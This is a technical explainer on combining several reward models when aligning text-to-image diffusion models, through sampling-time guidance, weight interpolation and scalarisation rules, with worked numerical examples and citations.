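# Combining several rewards in a diffusion model: at sampling time or by interpolating fine-tuned weights

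## One image generator, several rewards

A text-to-image diffusion model produces a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. Developers first train a base model on a large, general collection of images, but its pictures often leave out an object named in the prompt or have other flaws, such as a hand with too many fingers. To correct this, developers use reward models, which are functions that take a finished image, usually with its prompt, and return one number for some quality, such as aesthetics or prompt fidelity (how well the picture matches the words). Users often want several of these qualities at once, and they differ over the balance. To combine the rewards, developers can steer the unchanged base model while it is producing an image. They can also fine-tune a separate copy of it for each reward, and then average either the copies'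 model weights (the numbers that make up a neural network) or their predictions at each step. Or they can train a single model on all the rewards, with a balance that is fixed in advance or that each user supplies as an input.

In *Diffusion Blend* (2025), Cheng, Doudi and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on the single prompt "an orange colored sandwich", using two reward models, ImageReward for prompt fidelity and VILA for aesthetics. Suppose the generator produces two pictures for this prompt. The first is a flat, badly lit picture of an orange sandwich, and the second is an attractive photograph of a brown one. Suppose ImageReward scores them 0.5 and 0.2, and VILA scores them 0.1 and 0.4 (the numbers are invented). The two rewards rank the pictures in opposite orders, and which picture is better depends on how much the user cares about the colour.

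The scores themselves come from human judgements. To build ImageReward, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, took real users' prompts with four to nine images each and had trained annotators rank the images, which yielded 136,892 compared pairs over 8,878 prompts. For each pair, training minimises

```
loss = -log sigmoid( r(prompt, preferred image) - r(prompt, other image) )
```

where sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + exp(-u)) turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the first image wins. Only the gap matters, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, point out, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. A score of zero therefore has no fixed meaning, and two reward models share no common unit, which any rule for combining them has to deal with.

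"Prompt fidelity" is also a slightly imprecise label for ImageReward. Its annotators rated each image for match to the prompt, visual quality and harmlessness before ranking the images by overall preference, so the score mixes all of these. VILA, which Ke and colleagues trained in 2023 on users' comments about images, is closer to a pure aesthetic score. Cheng and colleagues also use a reward that isn't learned, which measures how well an image compresses as a JPEG file. A reward of this kind has no gradient for a sampler to follow.

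### From noise to an image

To train a diffusion model, developers take a clean image x_0 and mix it with Gaussian noise:

```
x_t = a_t * x_0 + s_t * noise
```

The index t runs from 0 (clean) to T (almost pure noise). As t grows, the signal scale a_t shrinks towards zero and the noise scale s_t grows. The network receives x_t, t and the prompt, and learns to predict the added noise.

To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, x_T, and removes noise step by step until it reaches a clean image, x_0. At each step t, the network predicts the noise in x_t. This prediction sets the mean of a Gaussian distribution over slightly cleaner images, from which the sampler draws x_(t-1). *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) writes the whole process as a chain of these Gaussian draws. Some faster samplers compute each step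 deterministically instead of drawing at random. Stable Diffusion, the family of generators that much of this research uses, does all of this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

Two quantities from this process recur in almost every method for using rewards. The first is the score, the gradient of log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the distribution of noisy images at level t. It points in the direction in which a small change to the noisy image raises its log-probability fastest. *Which Tokens to Merge?* (2026) describes it as a field of arrows pointing towards regions of more likely images. (It is unrelated to the scores that reward models output.) The network already supplies the score, because it equals the predicted noise divided by -s_t.

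The second quantity is the predicted clean image, or Tweedie estimate, after the statistical formula behind it:

```
predicted x_0 = ( x_t + s_t^2 * score ) / a_t
              = ( x_t - s_t * predicted noise ) / a_t
```

The second line shows that the formula subtracts the network's estimate of the noise and then undoes the shrinking. With a perfect network, the result is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind x_t, weighted by how plausible each is. This is a useful preview because a reward model made for finished pictures can score it at any step. But the average may not itself be a plausible picture. If x_t is equally compatible with an orange sandwich and a brown one, the estimate is a blur of the two, and the reward of the blur is generally not the average of the two rewards.

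Xu and colleagues tracked ImageReward's scores for the predicted clean image over 40 denoising steps. Every generation scored low up to about step 15. Some good ones began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores generally separated good generations from bad only after step 30. The picture's layout may be largely settled by then, which is a problem for any method that relies on early scores.

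### The objective and the tilted distribution

Simply maximising a reward is a poor goal. A generator under that pressure drifts towards whatever images exploit the reward model's flaws, and loses variety on the way. The usual objective therefore has a second term:

```
maximise over p:   average of r(x) under p  -  alpha * KL(p || p_base)
```

Here p is the distribution of images from the adjusted generator, and p_base is the distribution from the base model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p || p_base) is the average of log(p(x)/p_base(x)) over images x drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as p moves away from p_base. The KL weight alpha sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

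This problem has an exact solution for each prompt, the tilted distribution:

```
p*(x) = p_base(x) * exp( r(x)/alpha ) / Z
```

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting p* into the objective shows why: the objective becomes alpha * log Z - alpha * KL(p || p*), whose first part does not depend on p and whose second part is largest, at zero, when p = p*. With a small alpha, as Lai and colleagues explain, the distribution concentrates on high-reward images, diversity falls and the risk of reward hacking rises. A large alpha keeps the generator close to the base model and limits what it can gain.

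For several rewards, the standard move is to replace r by a weighted sum, r(x) = w_1 r_1(x) + ... + w_m r_m(x). The preference weights w are non-negative, sum to one, and belong to the user; they are a different thing from the model weights inside the network. The target becomes

```
p_w(x)  proportional to  p_base(x) * exp( (w_1 r_1(x) + ... + w_m r_m(x)) / alpha )
```

Suppose the base model produces the two sandwiches equally often and alpha is 0.1, the value that Cheng and colleagues use in their main experiments. With a weight of 0.8 on ImageReward and 0.2 on VILA, the orange sandwich has a weighted reward of 0.42 and the brown one 0.24. Dividing the gap of 0.18 by alpha gives 1.8, and exp(1.8) is about 6, so the orange sandwich becomes about six times as likely as the brown one. Equal weights make the two equally likely, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 reverse the ratio. Raising alpha to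 1 reduces the sixfold ratio to 1.2.

Because the weights sum to one, p_w is also proportional to the product of the single-reward tilted distributions, each raised to the power of its weight. In principle, then, a set of generators each tuned to one reward contains the information needed for every balance of the rewards. This identity holds for finished images but generally not for the noisy images a sampler works on, so methods that combine tuned models step by step need either an approximation or a different objective.

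Writing down p_w is much easier than sampling from it. Computing Z would mean summing over all possible images, and a diffusion model produces samples without offering a practical way to read off the probability of a given picture. Cheng and colleagues show what an exact sampler would need instead, which is an extra term in the score at every step:

```
tilted score = base score + gradient of log( average of exp( r(x_0)/alpha ) given x_t )
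```

The sampler cannot compute this term exactly either, because the average runs over all the clean images that the base model could still reach from x_t. It can estimate the term from the predicted clean image. Alternatively, developers can fine-tune the network so that its predictions approximately include the term. They usually do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates images, the reward model scores the finished images, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The KL term for finished images is hard to evaluate, so developers replace it with the sum of the KL divergences at the individual denoising steps, which is an upper bound on it.

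### Comparing trade-offs

With one reward, the generator with the higher average is better, but with two, many pairs of generators have no natural order. Researchers therefore use a weaker comparison, in which one generator Pareto-dominates another if its average is at least as high on every reward and strictly higher on at least one. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) defines the Pareto front as the set of generators that no attainable generator dominates. A user moving along the front can raise one reward only by lowering another.

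Take four generators with these invented average scores:

| Generator | Prompt fidelity | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 |

B dominates D because it is better on both rewards. None of the four dominates A, B or C, so those three form the front among them. The choice between the three is a matter of taste, but someone who cares only about these two rewards has no reason to pick D.

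The same dominance relation can sort single images. *POCA* (2026), a training method for pictures that contain written text, finds the images in each batch that no other image beats on text accuracy and aesthetics together, and those that are dominated outright. The true front is unknown for whole generators. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) note in *Rewarded soups* that better data or a better training algorithm could always push it outwards, so they compare fronts only under a shared training procedure.

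Hypervolume measures a set of results by the volume of reward space that the set dominates, starting from a fixed reference point. With two rewards, it is an area. From the reference point (0, 0), generator A covers a rectangle 4 wide and 1 high, with area 4. B adds the part of its 3-by-3 square that lies above A's rectangle, which is 6, and C adds 1, for a total of 11. D lies inside B's square, so it adds nothing. Without B, the other three would cover only 8. A set's hypervolume therefore increases both when it reaches farther out and when it fills the middle of the range.

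The hypervolume also depends on the reference point. Measured from (1, 1), the total is 4, all of it from B. Rescaling one reward also changes the relative contributions, so two hypervolumes are comparable only if they share a reference point and reward scales. Rame and colleagues instead measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. With the ideal point at (4, 4) and the lower corner at (0, 0), the example would score 16 - 11 = 5.

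### Where the preference weights enter

Zhang and colleagues sort sampling-time methods into three groups. Some need the reward's gradient, some need only its value, and some need no access to the reward because they use models already tuned separately for each reward.

Reward-gradient methods score the predicted clean image at each denoising step and nudge the sample in the direction that raises the weighted reward. The user's weights multiply the gradients of the individual rewards at every step, and the model itself does not change.

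Particle and search methods need only reward values. They denoise several partial samples, called particles, or try several continuations of one sample, and keep or copy those whose predicted clean images score well. The sampler applies the reward weights each time it computes the combined score used for selection.

The remaining routes involve fine-tuning, which developers often do with LoRA adapters to save memory. The original weight matrix W stays frozen while training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, and the layer then uses W + BA. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the adapter has rank 4, the rank Cheng and colleagues use, B and A together hold 8,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. Storing one adapter per reward therefore takes little space.

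Weight interpolation averages the parameters of several models, each fine-tuned from the same base model on a different reward, into a single network that Rame and colleagues call a rewarded soup. The averaging coefficients are the user's weights for the rewards, applied after all training and before sampling.

Denoising-step blending keeps the tuned models separate. At each step, every model makes a prediction from the same partly denoised sample, and the sampler updates the sample using an average of the predictions, weighted as the user chose.

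When a diffusion model is trained on several rewards, the reward weights can be chosen before training or when a user requests an image. In fixed-weight training, the developer chooses the weights beforehand and fine-tunes one model on the weighted sum of the rewards, so everyone who uses that model gets the same trade-off. Some methods don't use a sum. BalancedPO, for example, takes a majority vote among the rewards, according to *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026). A preference-conditioned model, such as the one Golan and colleagues train, receives the weights as an extra input alongside the prompt. It is trained on many different weightings, and each user supplies their own when requesting an image.

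## Scaling the rewards and choosing a combination rule

Preference weights multiply reward scores, so their effect depends on how widely those scores vary. Suppose that across the images for one prompt, fidelity and aesthetics scores both average zero, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Image X is two standard deviations above average on fidelity (0.2) and average on aesthetics. Image Y is average on fidelity and half a standard deviation above average on aesthetics (0.5). With equal weights, the combined score is 0.10 for X and 0.25 for Y. At an alpha of 0.1, the tilt raises Y's probability relative to X's by a factor of exp(1.5), about 4.5, even though X is further above average in standard deviations. Because aesthetics scores vary ten times as much as fidelity scores, a 50:50 weighting has the same effect as weighting fidelity and aesthetics about 9:91 after scaling them to equal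 spread.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) derived the general rule in *MO-GRPO* while studying language-model training. When rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with their unweighted sum equals its standard deviation divided by the sum's standard deviation. In the example, this correlation is 0.10 for fidelity and 0.995 for aesthetics.

The scales of real reward models can differ by far more than a factor of ten. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) lists scores for five prompts about a deer and oranges. ImageReward scores range from -0.03 to 1.75, while scores from PickScore, a model trained to predict which image people prefer, range from 0.207 to 0.236. The first range is about 60 times as wide as the second.

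### Putting the rewards on one scale

The simplest remedy is a fixed shift and rescaling. Cheng and colleagues map VILA's output r, which lies between 0 and 1, to 4r - 2, which lies between -2 and 2. They also subtract 19 from PickScore. (Their PickScore values were presumably about a hundred times larger than the ones above, so even a single reward model can come in different units.)

Under a weighted sum, subtracting 19 from every image's score changes nothing, because only the gaps between scores matter, but multiplying VILA by four quadruples its influence. The factor of four seems to have been a good choice, since tuning on VILA alone raised the average rescaled score by 0.61, close to the 0.63 gain in ImageReward from tuning on ImageReward alone. On VILA's original scale, the gain would have been only 0.15.

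A fixed rescaling ignores differences between prompts. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* plots the scores of 50 images for each of 20 prompts under one reward model, and both the range and the highest score vary from prompt to prompt. A method that generates several images per prompt can therefore standardise each reward within the prompt:

```
standardised r_i(x) = ( r_i(x) - mean of r_i for this prompt ) / ( standard deviation of r_i for this prompt )
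```

Golan and colleagues do this when training their preference-conditioned model. Ichihara and colleagues show that, with K uncorrelated rewards, each standardised reward has the same correlation with the sum, 1/sqrt(K), and that shifting the original scores or rescaling them by a positive factor doesn't change the ranking.

They also tested the effect by training a Llama language model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under the plain sum, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model had stopped writing Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. With standardised rewards, readability ended at 0.69 and accuracy at 0.66, both slightly above where they began.

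Each reward has to be standardised before the rewards are added. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider two outputs and two yes-or-no rewards. If the first output earns nothing and the second earns one reward, standardising the sum gives -0.71 and 0.71. The values are the same if the second output earns both rewards, so earning both has the same effect on training as earning one. Standardising each reward before adding gives the second output 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both.

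However, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that standardising per prompt gives a reward more weight on prompts where it varies little, because it divides by the standard deviation. If every picture for "a cat" clearly shows a cat, the remaining differences in fidelity score may be mostly noise, and standardising scales them up to the same spread as real differences on other prompts. A sampler that makes one image at a time also has no group to standardise over, so its developer would have to measure each reward's typical spread on base-model images beforehand.

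Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, instead replace each score by an estimated win rate against other images that the base model made for the same prompt:

```
calibrated r(x_i) = average over j ≠ i of sigmoid( r(x_i) - r(x_j) )
```

The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it depends on the scale of the score gaps. A gap of 1.78, the ImageReward range above, becomes a win rate of 86%, while PickScore's 0.029 becomes 50.7%. The formula suits reward models whose score gaps already behave like log-odds, which ImageReward's training loss is designed to produce. Other scores need rescaling first.

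Putting rewards on the same scale also doesn't guarantee that they improve equally. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to raise than another, a language model often pursues the easy one whatever the weights. They therefore give the easy reward only when the hard one exceeds a threshold. For images, that could mean counting aesthetics only once the picture matches the prompt. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues more broadly that standardising rewards and adding them still weights them implicitly, and that conflicting rewards still pull a single model's updates in different directions.

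### Multiplying potentials, adding potentials and multiplying rewards

A potential is a positive factor, computed from a reward, that raises or lowers an image's chance of selection. The usual choice is exp(k * r), where r is the reward and k is its strength. With two rewards, a developer could multiply the potentials, add them, or multiply the rewards before taking the exponential, and these three rules give very different images.

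The table below shows the rewards and base-model shares for four types of image. Each reward has a strength of 5, as with equal preference weights and an alpha of 0.1 (0.5/0.1 = 5). Each column on the right shows the base shares multiplied by the combined factor and rescaled to sum to 100%.

| Type | Rewards | Base share | exp(5 r1) × exp(5 r2) | exp(5 r1) + exp(5 r2) | exp(5 × r1 × r2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
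| A | (1, 0) | 30% | 31% | 48% | 20% |
| B | (0, 1) | 30% | 31% | 48% | 20% |
| C | (0.7, 0.7) | 5% | 38% | 3.5% | 38% |
| D | (0, 0) | 35% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 23% |

Multiplying the potentials is the same as adding the rewards, because exp(5 r1) × exp(5 r2) = exp(5 (r1 + r2)), so it gives the tilted distribution for a weighted sum. C has the highest total, 1.4, and its share rises from 5% to 38%.

Adding the potentials gives a mixture of two tilted distributions, one for each reward. An image needs a high score on only one reward, so A and B take almost all the probability and C becomes rarer than in the base model. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) describes products of distributions as roughly an intersection and mixtures as a union. A developer who wants a mixture can get one by choosing a tuned model at random for each image.

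The mixture is also sensitive to constants that should not matter. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) shows that adding unnormalised densities weights each one by its normalising constant. If the second reward model scored every image one point higher, exp(5 r2) would grow 148-fold everywhere and B's share would rise from 48% to about 94%, but the product would not change. Since the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, this is a good reason not to add potentials unintentionally.

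Multiplying the rewards happens to give C 38% again. A, B and D all have a product of zero, so an image that is excellent on one reward scores no higher than one that fails on both, and D keeps 23%. The rule also fails with negative scores, which ImageReward often returns, because two bad scores of -1 multiply to +1, the same as two good scores of +1.

### What a weighted sum can reach

A weighted sum lets a high score on one reward make up for a low score on the other. We can see this by replacing C with a weaker compromise, E, that scores (0.4, 0.4) and has the same 5% base share. Neither A nor B dominates E, so E is on the Pareto front of single images. But no choice of weights ranks E first, because its weighted sum is always 0.4, while at least one of A and B scores 0.5 or more. With equal weights and the same strength as before, the tilted distribution is 48% A, 48% B and 3% E.

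The average rewards of that distribution are about (0.495, 0.495), but a user who asked for an even balance would get almost nothing but extremes. A plot of averages cannot distinguish this generator from one whose every picture scores about 0.5 on both rewards.

The weighted sum does very well when rewards are averaged over many samples, because a generator can mix different outputs. A generator that makes A half the time and B half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), so it dominates one that makes only E. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for reinforcement learning. If policies may act at random, the set of attainable averages is convex (it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members), and positive weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, though they can miss some if policies must be deterministic.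 *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses the same mixing argument to show that no policy dominates a suitable mixture of the policies found with linear weights.

A trade-off can be reachable in principle but hard to select by adjusting the weights. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, one action earns rewards of (0.2, 0.8) and the other earns (0.8, 0.2), so the two rewards sum to 1 for every mixture of the actions. With equal weights, all mixtures score the same, and with any other weights, one of the two actions alone scores highest. The KL penalty makes the shift between them more gradual. If the two options were equally common images and alpha were 0.1, raising the weight on the first reward from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the second image's share from 50% to 77%, and a weight of 0.8 would increase it to 97%.

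### Tchebycheff scalarisation

A scalarisation is any rule that turns several rewards into one number. Tchebycheff scalarisation, the main alternative to the weighted sum, looks only at the reward that falls furthest short of an ideal value z_i:

```
minimise over x:   max over i of  w_i * ( z_i - r_i(x) )
```

With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights, A and B each have a worst shortfall of 0.5, and E has 0.3, so E ranks first. The weights still affect the choice, and A ranks above E once the first reward's weight exceeds 0.625. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) states that linear weights miss every solution on a non-convex part of the front, while Tchebycheff weights can find them all.

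The result depends on whether the rule applies to single images or to a generator's averages. On averages, the even mix of A and B has a shortfall of only 0.25 and beats E, so the rule favors the extreme images again. A developer who wants every image to be a compromise has to apply the rule to each image separately.

One drawback is that D, which fails on both rewards, has the same worst shortfall as A, which fails on only one. Tilting the base model by the negative shortfall, again with an alpha of 0.1, raises E's share to 28% but leaves D with 27%. *DPRM* (2026), a method for discrete diffusion models, adds a small multiple of the weighted sum so that a higher average gives a higher score when the worst shortfalls tie.

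The developer also has to choose the ideal values carefully. If z_1 is set at 3 when no image can score above 1, the first reward will nearly always count as the worst one, and the other will have almost no effect. ImageReward has no fixed maximum, and the best attainable score varies by prompt, so a single ideal point for all prompts is hard to justify.

There is also a practical difficulty with the maximum, whose gradient comes from one reward at a time and switches abruptly when another becomes the worst. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu report, in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026), that fixed rules of this kind often make reinforcement learning unstable in robotics. The smooth version replaces the maximum with

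```
mu * log( sum over i of exp( w_i * ( z_i - r_i(x) ) / mu ) )
```

which approaches the maximum as mu shrinks. Methods that merely rank candidates don't need the smoothing. The tree-search sampler in *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026), for instance, accepts any rule that returns one number. Combining models that were each tuned on a single reward is less flexible, since the product of tilted distributions that it relies on matches only a weighted sum.

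In practice, Tchebycheff seems to help less than the theory might suggest. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) compared four scalarisations for steering a generative model and found that all reached fronts of the same quality. Golan and colleagues' smooth Tchebycheff variant also recovered a front similar to that of their weighted sum. The weighted sum is therefore a reasonable default. Tchebycheff is worth using mainly when an image that scores very badly on one reward is useless, however well it scores on the other.

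### Testing whether the rewards agree

Before choosing a rule, a developer can generate a few dozen base-model images for each of many prompts, score them with every reward, and compute the correlations between rewards within each prompt. Pooling images across prompts can overstate how much the rewards agree, because a prompt that the base model handles badly may lower all the scores.

A correlation near 1 means that two rewards largely duplicate each other, and a weighted sum then counts their shared part twice. For standardised rewards, Olaleye and colleagues give the covariance of reward k with the weighted sum as

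```
w_k + sum over j ≠ k of  w_j * correlation(j, k)
```

Suppose three rewards each have a weight of one third, the first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The first two then each have an effective weight of 0.63, and the third has 0.33. This needs no correction if the user cares about the three scores separately, but a user who thinks of the first two as one quality should drop one of them or split a single weight between them.

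Automatic decorrelation is riskier. Olaleye and colleagues tried it on language models and showed that when two rewards are weighted 1.0 and 0.3, any correlation above 0.55 gives the lower-weighted reward a negative weight. In a mathematics task where the two rewards were nearly identical, training reduced the lower-weighted one from 0.67 to 0.13.

Correlations on ordinary images can also miss a conflict that appears only when one reward is optimized strongly. A further test that takes little compute is to select the best of many images by one reward and check how the other scores change. Xu and colleagues did this with 64 images per prompt. Selecting by ImageReward raised the average ImageReward score from 0.11 to 1.34, and selecting by PickScore raised it to 0.70. Selecting by PickScore therefore achieved about half the gain of selecting by ImageReward, which suggests that the two rewards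 overlap substantially but are not duplicates.

Fine-tuning on one reward applies even more optimization pressure, and a short test may not reveal the resulting conflict with other rewards. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* tracked four rewards while training only on CLIP, which measures how well image and text match. After 200 steps, CLIP had risen by 3.4% and the two human-preference scores, HPS and HP, had fallen by less than 0.1%. By step 400, CLIP was up 7.3%, HPS was down 2.8% and HP was down 4.4%.

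The choice of which reward to tune on also matters. When Lee and colleagues tuned the generator SDXL on the aesthetic score VILA with a standard preference-training method, its images beat the base model's 82% of the time on VILA but only 46% of the time on a measure of prompt match. Tuning on the prompt-match measure instead gave win rates of 51% on that measure and 56% on VILA. Only tuning for aesthetics made the other measure worse, an asymmetry that a single correlation coefficient cannot show.

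All of these tests compare averages or correlations, so they can miss a generator that alternates between extremes. The joint domination rate, from *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, is the share of images that beat their baseline on every reward, and the joint collapse rate is the share that do worse on every reward. The paper's method reached a joint domination rate of 48% with two rewards, but only 17% with four.

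## Adding reward gradients at each denoising step

The most direct way to use several rewards at sampling time is to follow their gradients. With two rewards, a step from x_t to x_(t-1) works as follows:

1. The network predicts the noise in x_t, which gives the mean of the next Gaussian draw and the predicted clean image.
2. Each reward model scores the predicted clean image, after the decoder has turned it into pixels.
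3. Backpropagation through the reward model, the decoder and the diffusion network gives the gradient of each score with respect to x_t.
4. The sampler multiplies the gradients by the preference weights and adds them.
5. It shifts the mean along the result and draws x_(t-1) around the new mean.

Cheng and colleagues, who use this method as a baseline, write the update as

```
g_i      = gradient, with respect to x_t, of r_i( predicted x_0 )
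new mean = base mean + ( c_t * v_t / alpha ) * ( w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 )
```

Here v_t is the variance of the draw, and c_t is a factor that changes exponentially with the step number. A user can set new weights for every image and add a reward just by adding its gradient. However, the backpropagation made sampling about 22 times slower in these tests.

The factor v_t appears because multiplying a Gaussian density with mean m and variance v by exp(s * x) gives another Gaussian with the same variance and mean m + v * s. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) derive the shift for a tilted distribution this way in *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance*. In their exact formula, s is the gradient of a log-average over all the ways the image could still turn out. They then replace the log-average with the reward of one predicted clean image, as the update above does.

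### Dividing each gradient by its length

Cheng and colleagues then normalise the gradients before adding them:

```
w_1 * g_1 / ||g_1||  +  w_2 * g_2 / ||g_2||
```

Dividing each reward's gradient by its length removes the problem of units. Multiplying VILA's scores by four also multiplies its gradient by four, and the division cancels that factor. The sampler doesn't need a group of images to standardise over, or any measurements made beforehand.

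But the length of a gradient also matters, because it is the slope of the reward. Suppose the fidelity gradient has length 10 and the aesthetic gradient has length 0.1. Normalising gives them the same length, whatever the reason for the difference. This helps if the aesthetic gradient is short because its reward model uses a small scale. If it is short because the picture is already about as attractive as any small change could make it, normalising makes the sampler push as hard for aesthetics as for fidelity, in a direction that may be mostly noise.

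Normalising the gradients also makes the weights harder to interpret. The effective weight on a reward is w_i divided by the length of its gradient, which differs between steps and between images, so the update no longer follows the gradient of any fixed weighted sum of the rewards. Alpha becomes just a step size that the developer has to tune. In the tilted distribution, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving alpha, but doubling a reward doesn't change its normalised gradient.

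### When the gradients conflict

Suppose a noisy image is described by only two numbers, and the two rewards have gradients g_1 = (4, 0) and g_2 = (-1, 1). A small step changes each reward roughly in proportion to the step's dot product with that reward's gradient. Adding the gradients with weights of 1/2 gives (1.5, 0.5). Its dot product is 6 with g_1 and -1 with g_2, so a step in this direction raises the first reward and lowers the second.

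Normalising gives (0.15, 0.35) instead, and both dot products are now positive (0.59 and 0.21). With two rewards and equal weights, a small normalised step never lowers either reward, because neither unit vector can outweigh the other. This is not guaranteed with unequal weights or three rewards.

However, the opposing parts still cancel, so the normalised combination has a length of 0.38, whereas two gradients in full agreement would give 1. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (-1, 0), equal weights give a sum of zero, and the sampler takes an ordinary base-model step. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give (0.2, 0), a weak push towards the first reward and against the second. Changing the weights at a fixed alpha therefore also changes the strength of guidance.

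When the two reward gradients cancel, an image with a different layout might still score well on both rewards, because the gradients describe only small changes to the current image.

*PROUD* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) computes the weights from the gradients. It builds on multiple gradient descent, which uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. In the example, this puts a weight of 0.23 on g_1 and 0.77 on g_2, giving (0.15, 0.77), which raises both rewards at the same rate. When the shortest average is zero, as it must be for every Pareto-optimal image, no small change can be relied on to raise every reward.

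Far from the Pareto front, PROUD chooses, from the directions that improve every reward, the one closest to the base model's own denoising direction. Near the front, it denoises normally, without using the rewards. Its experiments include one on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, with one reward for a white square in the middle of the image and another for a grey square. Multiple gradient descent without the diffusion model produced meaningless images. Adding multiple gradient descent to the denoising step with a fixed coefficient worked better, but sometimes produced less realistic images than PROUD did.

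PROUD takes no preference weights, which is a serious drawback for a user with a particular balance in mind. It also needs an extra term, which pushes the scores of a batch of images apart, to cover the front more evenly. The user can choose from the resulting spread of compromises but can't ask for one directly. The test rewards were also unusually easy to handle. They measure distance from a colour, and PROUD computes their gradients on the noisy image itself, where a learned aesthetic score would be unreliable.

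### Why guidance misses the tilted distribution

The exact correction is the gradient of log( average of exp(r(x_0)/alpha) given x_t ). Guidance replaces it with the gradient of r(predicted x_0)/alpha. This computes the reward of one average image instead of averaging over many, and it drops the exponential, which would give high-reward images more weight.

The two sandwiches illustrate the effect of the exponential. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the gap between their weighted rewards, divided by alpha, was 1.8. Let q be the probability, given x_t, that the base model will end up with the orange one. As q rises, the exact log-average increases at a rate of 5.05/(1 + 5.05q), which is 3.4 at q = 0.1 and 0.9 at q = 0.9. The average reward divided by alpha increases at a rate of 1.8 in both cases. The exact correction towards a good outcome is therefore stronger when that outcome is unlikely and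 weaker when it is nearly certain. Guidance based on the average reward is too weak at first and too strong later, and scoring a blurred prediction adds more error.

A weighted sum of separate gradients has another shortcoming. The exact correction for the combined reward depends on whether the same clean images tend to score well on both rewards. To second order, the log-average includes the term

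```
w_1 * w_2 * covariance( r_1, r_2 given x_t ) / alpha^2
```

and adding the gradients of r_1 and r_2 leaves it out. The omission matters more when alpha is small.

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, worked out how far guidance misses in a case simple enough to solve exactly. They considered methods that estimate the log-average from a few sampled clean images, often just one. Their base distribution is a Gaussian, and the reward is -||x - a||^2, which is highest at a target point a. For a base variance of 1 and one sample, their formulas give:

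| Alpha | Shift of the mean towards a: exact | Shift: guidance | Remaining variance: exact | Remaining variance: guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 128% | 20% | 2% |

Guidance moves the average past the target and removes most of the variety that the tilted distribution would keep. This happens even with a perfect base model and a perfectly smooth reward, so flaws in a learned reward model can't fully explain reward hacking. Using more samples helps very slowly, because k samples provably move the result by at most a constant multiple of sqrt(log k).

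In this Gaussian setting, the average one-sample gradient equals the gradient at the predicted clean image, so the same errors affect the usual method. A weighted sum of two such rewards with targets a_1 and a_2 differs only by a constant from a single reward with target w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2. A user who wants a compromise between the two targets can therefore expect the same overshoot and loss of variety.

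### Reward damping

Dandapanthula and Boffi's remedy is to weaken the guidance while the outcome is still uncertain. In terms of alpha, their schedule replaces the factor 1/alpha by

```
1 / ( alpha + 2 * s_t^2 )
```

where s_t^2 is the variance of the clean images still reachable from x_t. With alpha and the base variance both equal to 1, guidance starts at a third of its full strength and reaches full strength at the last step. For a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, this recovers the exact tilt. A weaker but constant guidance strength doesn't. Nobody knows the variance for real images, so the authors treat the base spread as a setting to tune. The schedule needs no extra computation.

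The tests of damping used FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, and one reward at a time. With a reward for brightness in the top right of the picture, ordinary guidance removed a welder from the scene. With a reward for blueness, it produced a flat blue picture without the artist or the candles named in the prompt, and in another picture it washed the orange out of a fox's fur. With damping, the welder and the artist stayed in their pictures, and the fox stayed orange while its sweater and the background turned blue.

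Guidance with ImageReward failed more subtly. A picture of an archaeologist looked unnatural and lacked the requested brush. In a market scene, the lamps became brighter while everything else stayed washed out. A picture of a miner left the scene undivided, despite the instruction to split it in two. Damping corrected all three. Across the experiments, it limited reward hacking at least as well as using eight samples per step, with an eighth of the computation. None of the experiments tested conflicting rewards, and one damping schedule may not suit two rewards that vary by different amounts.

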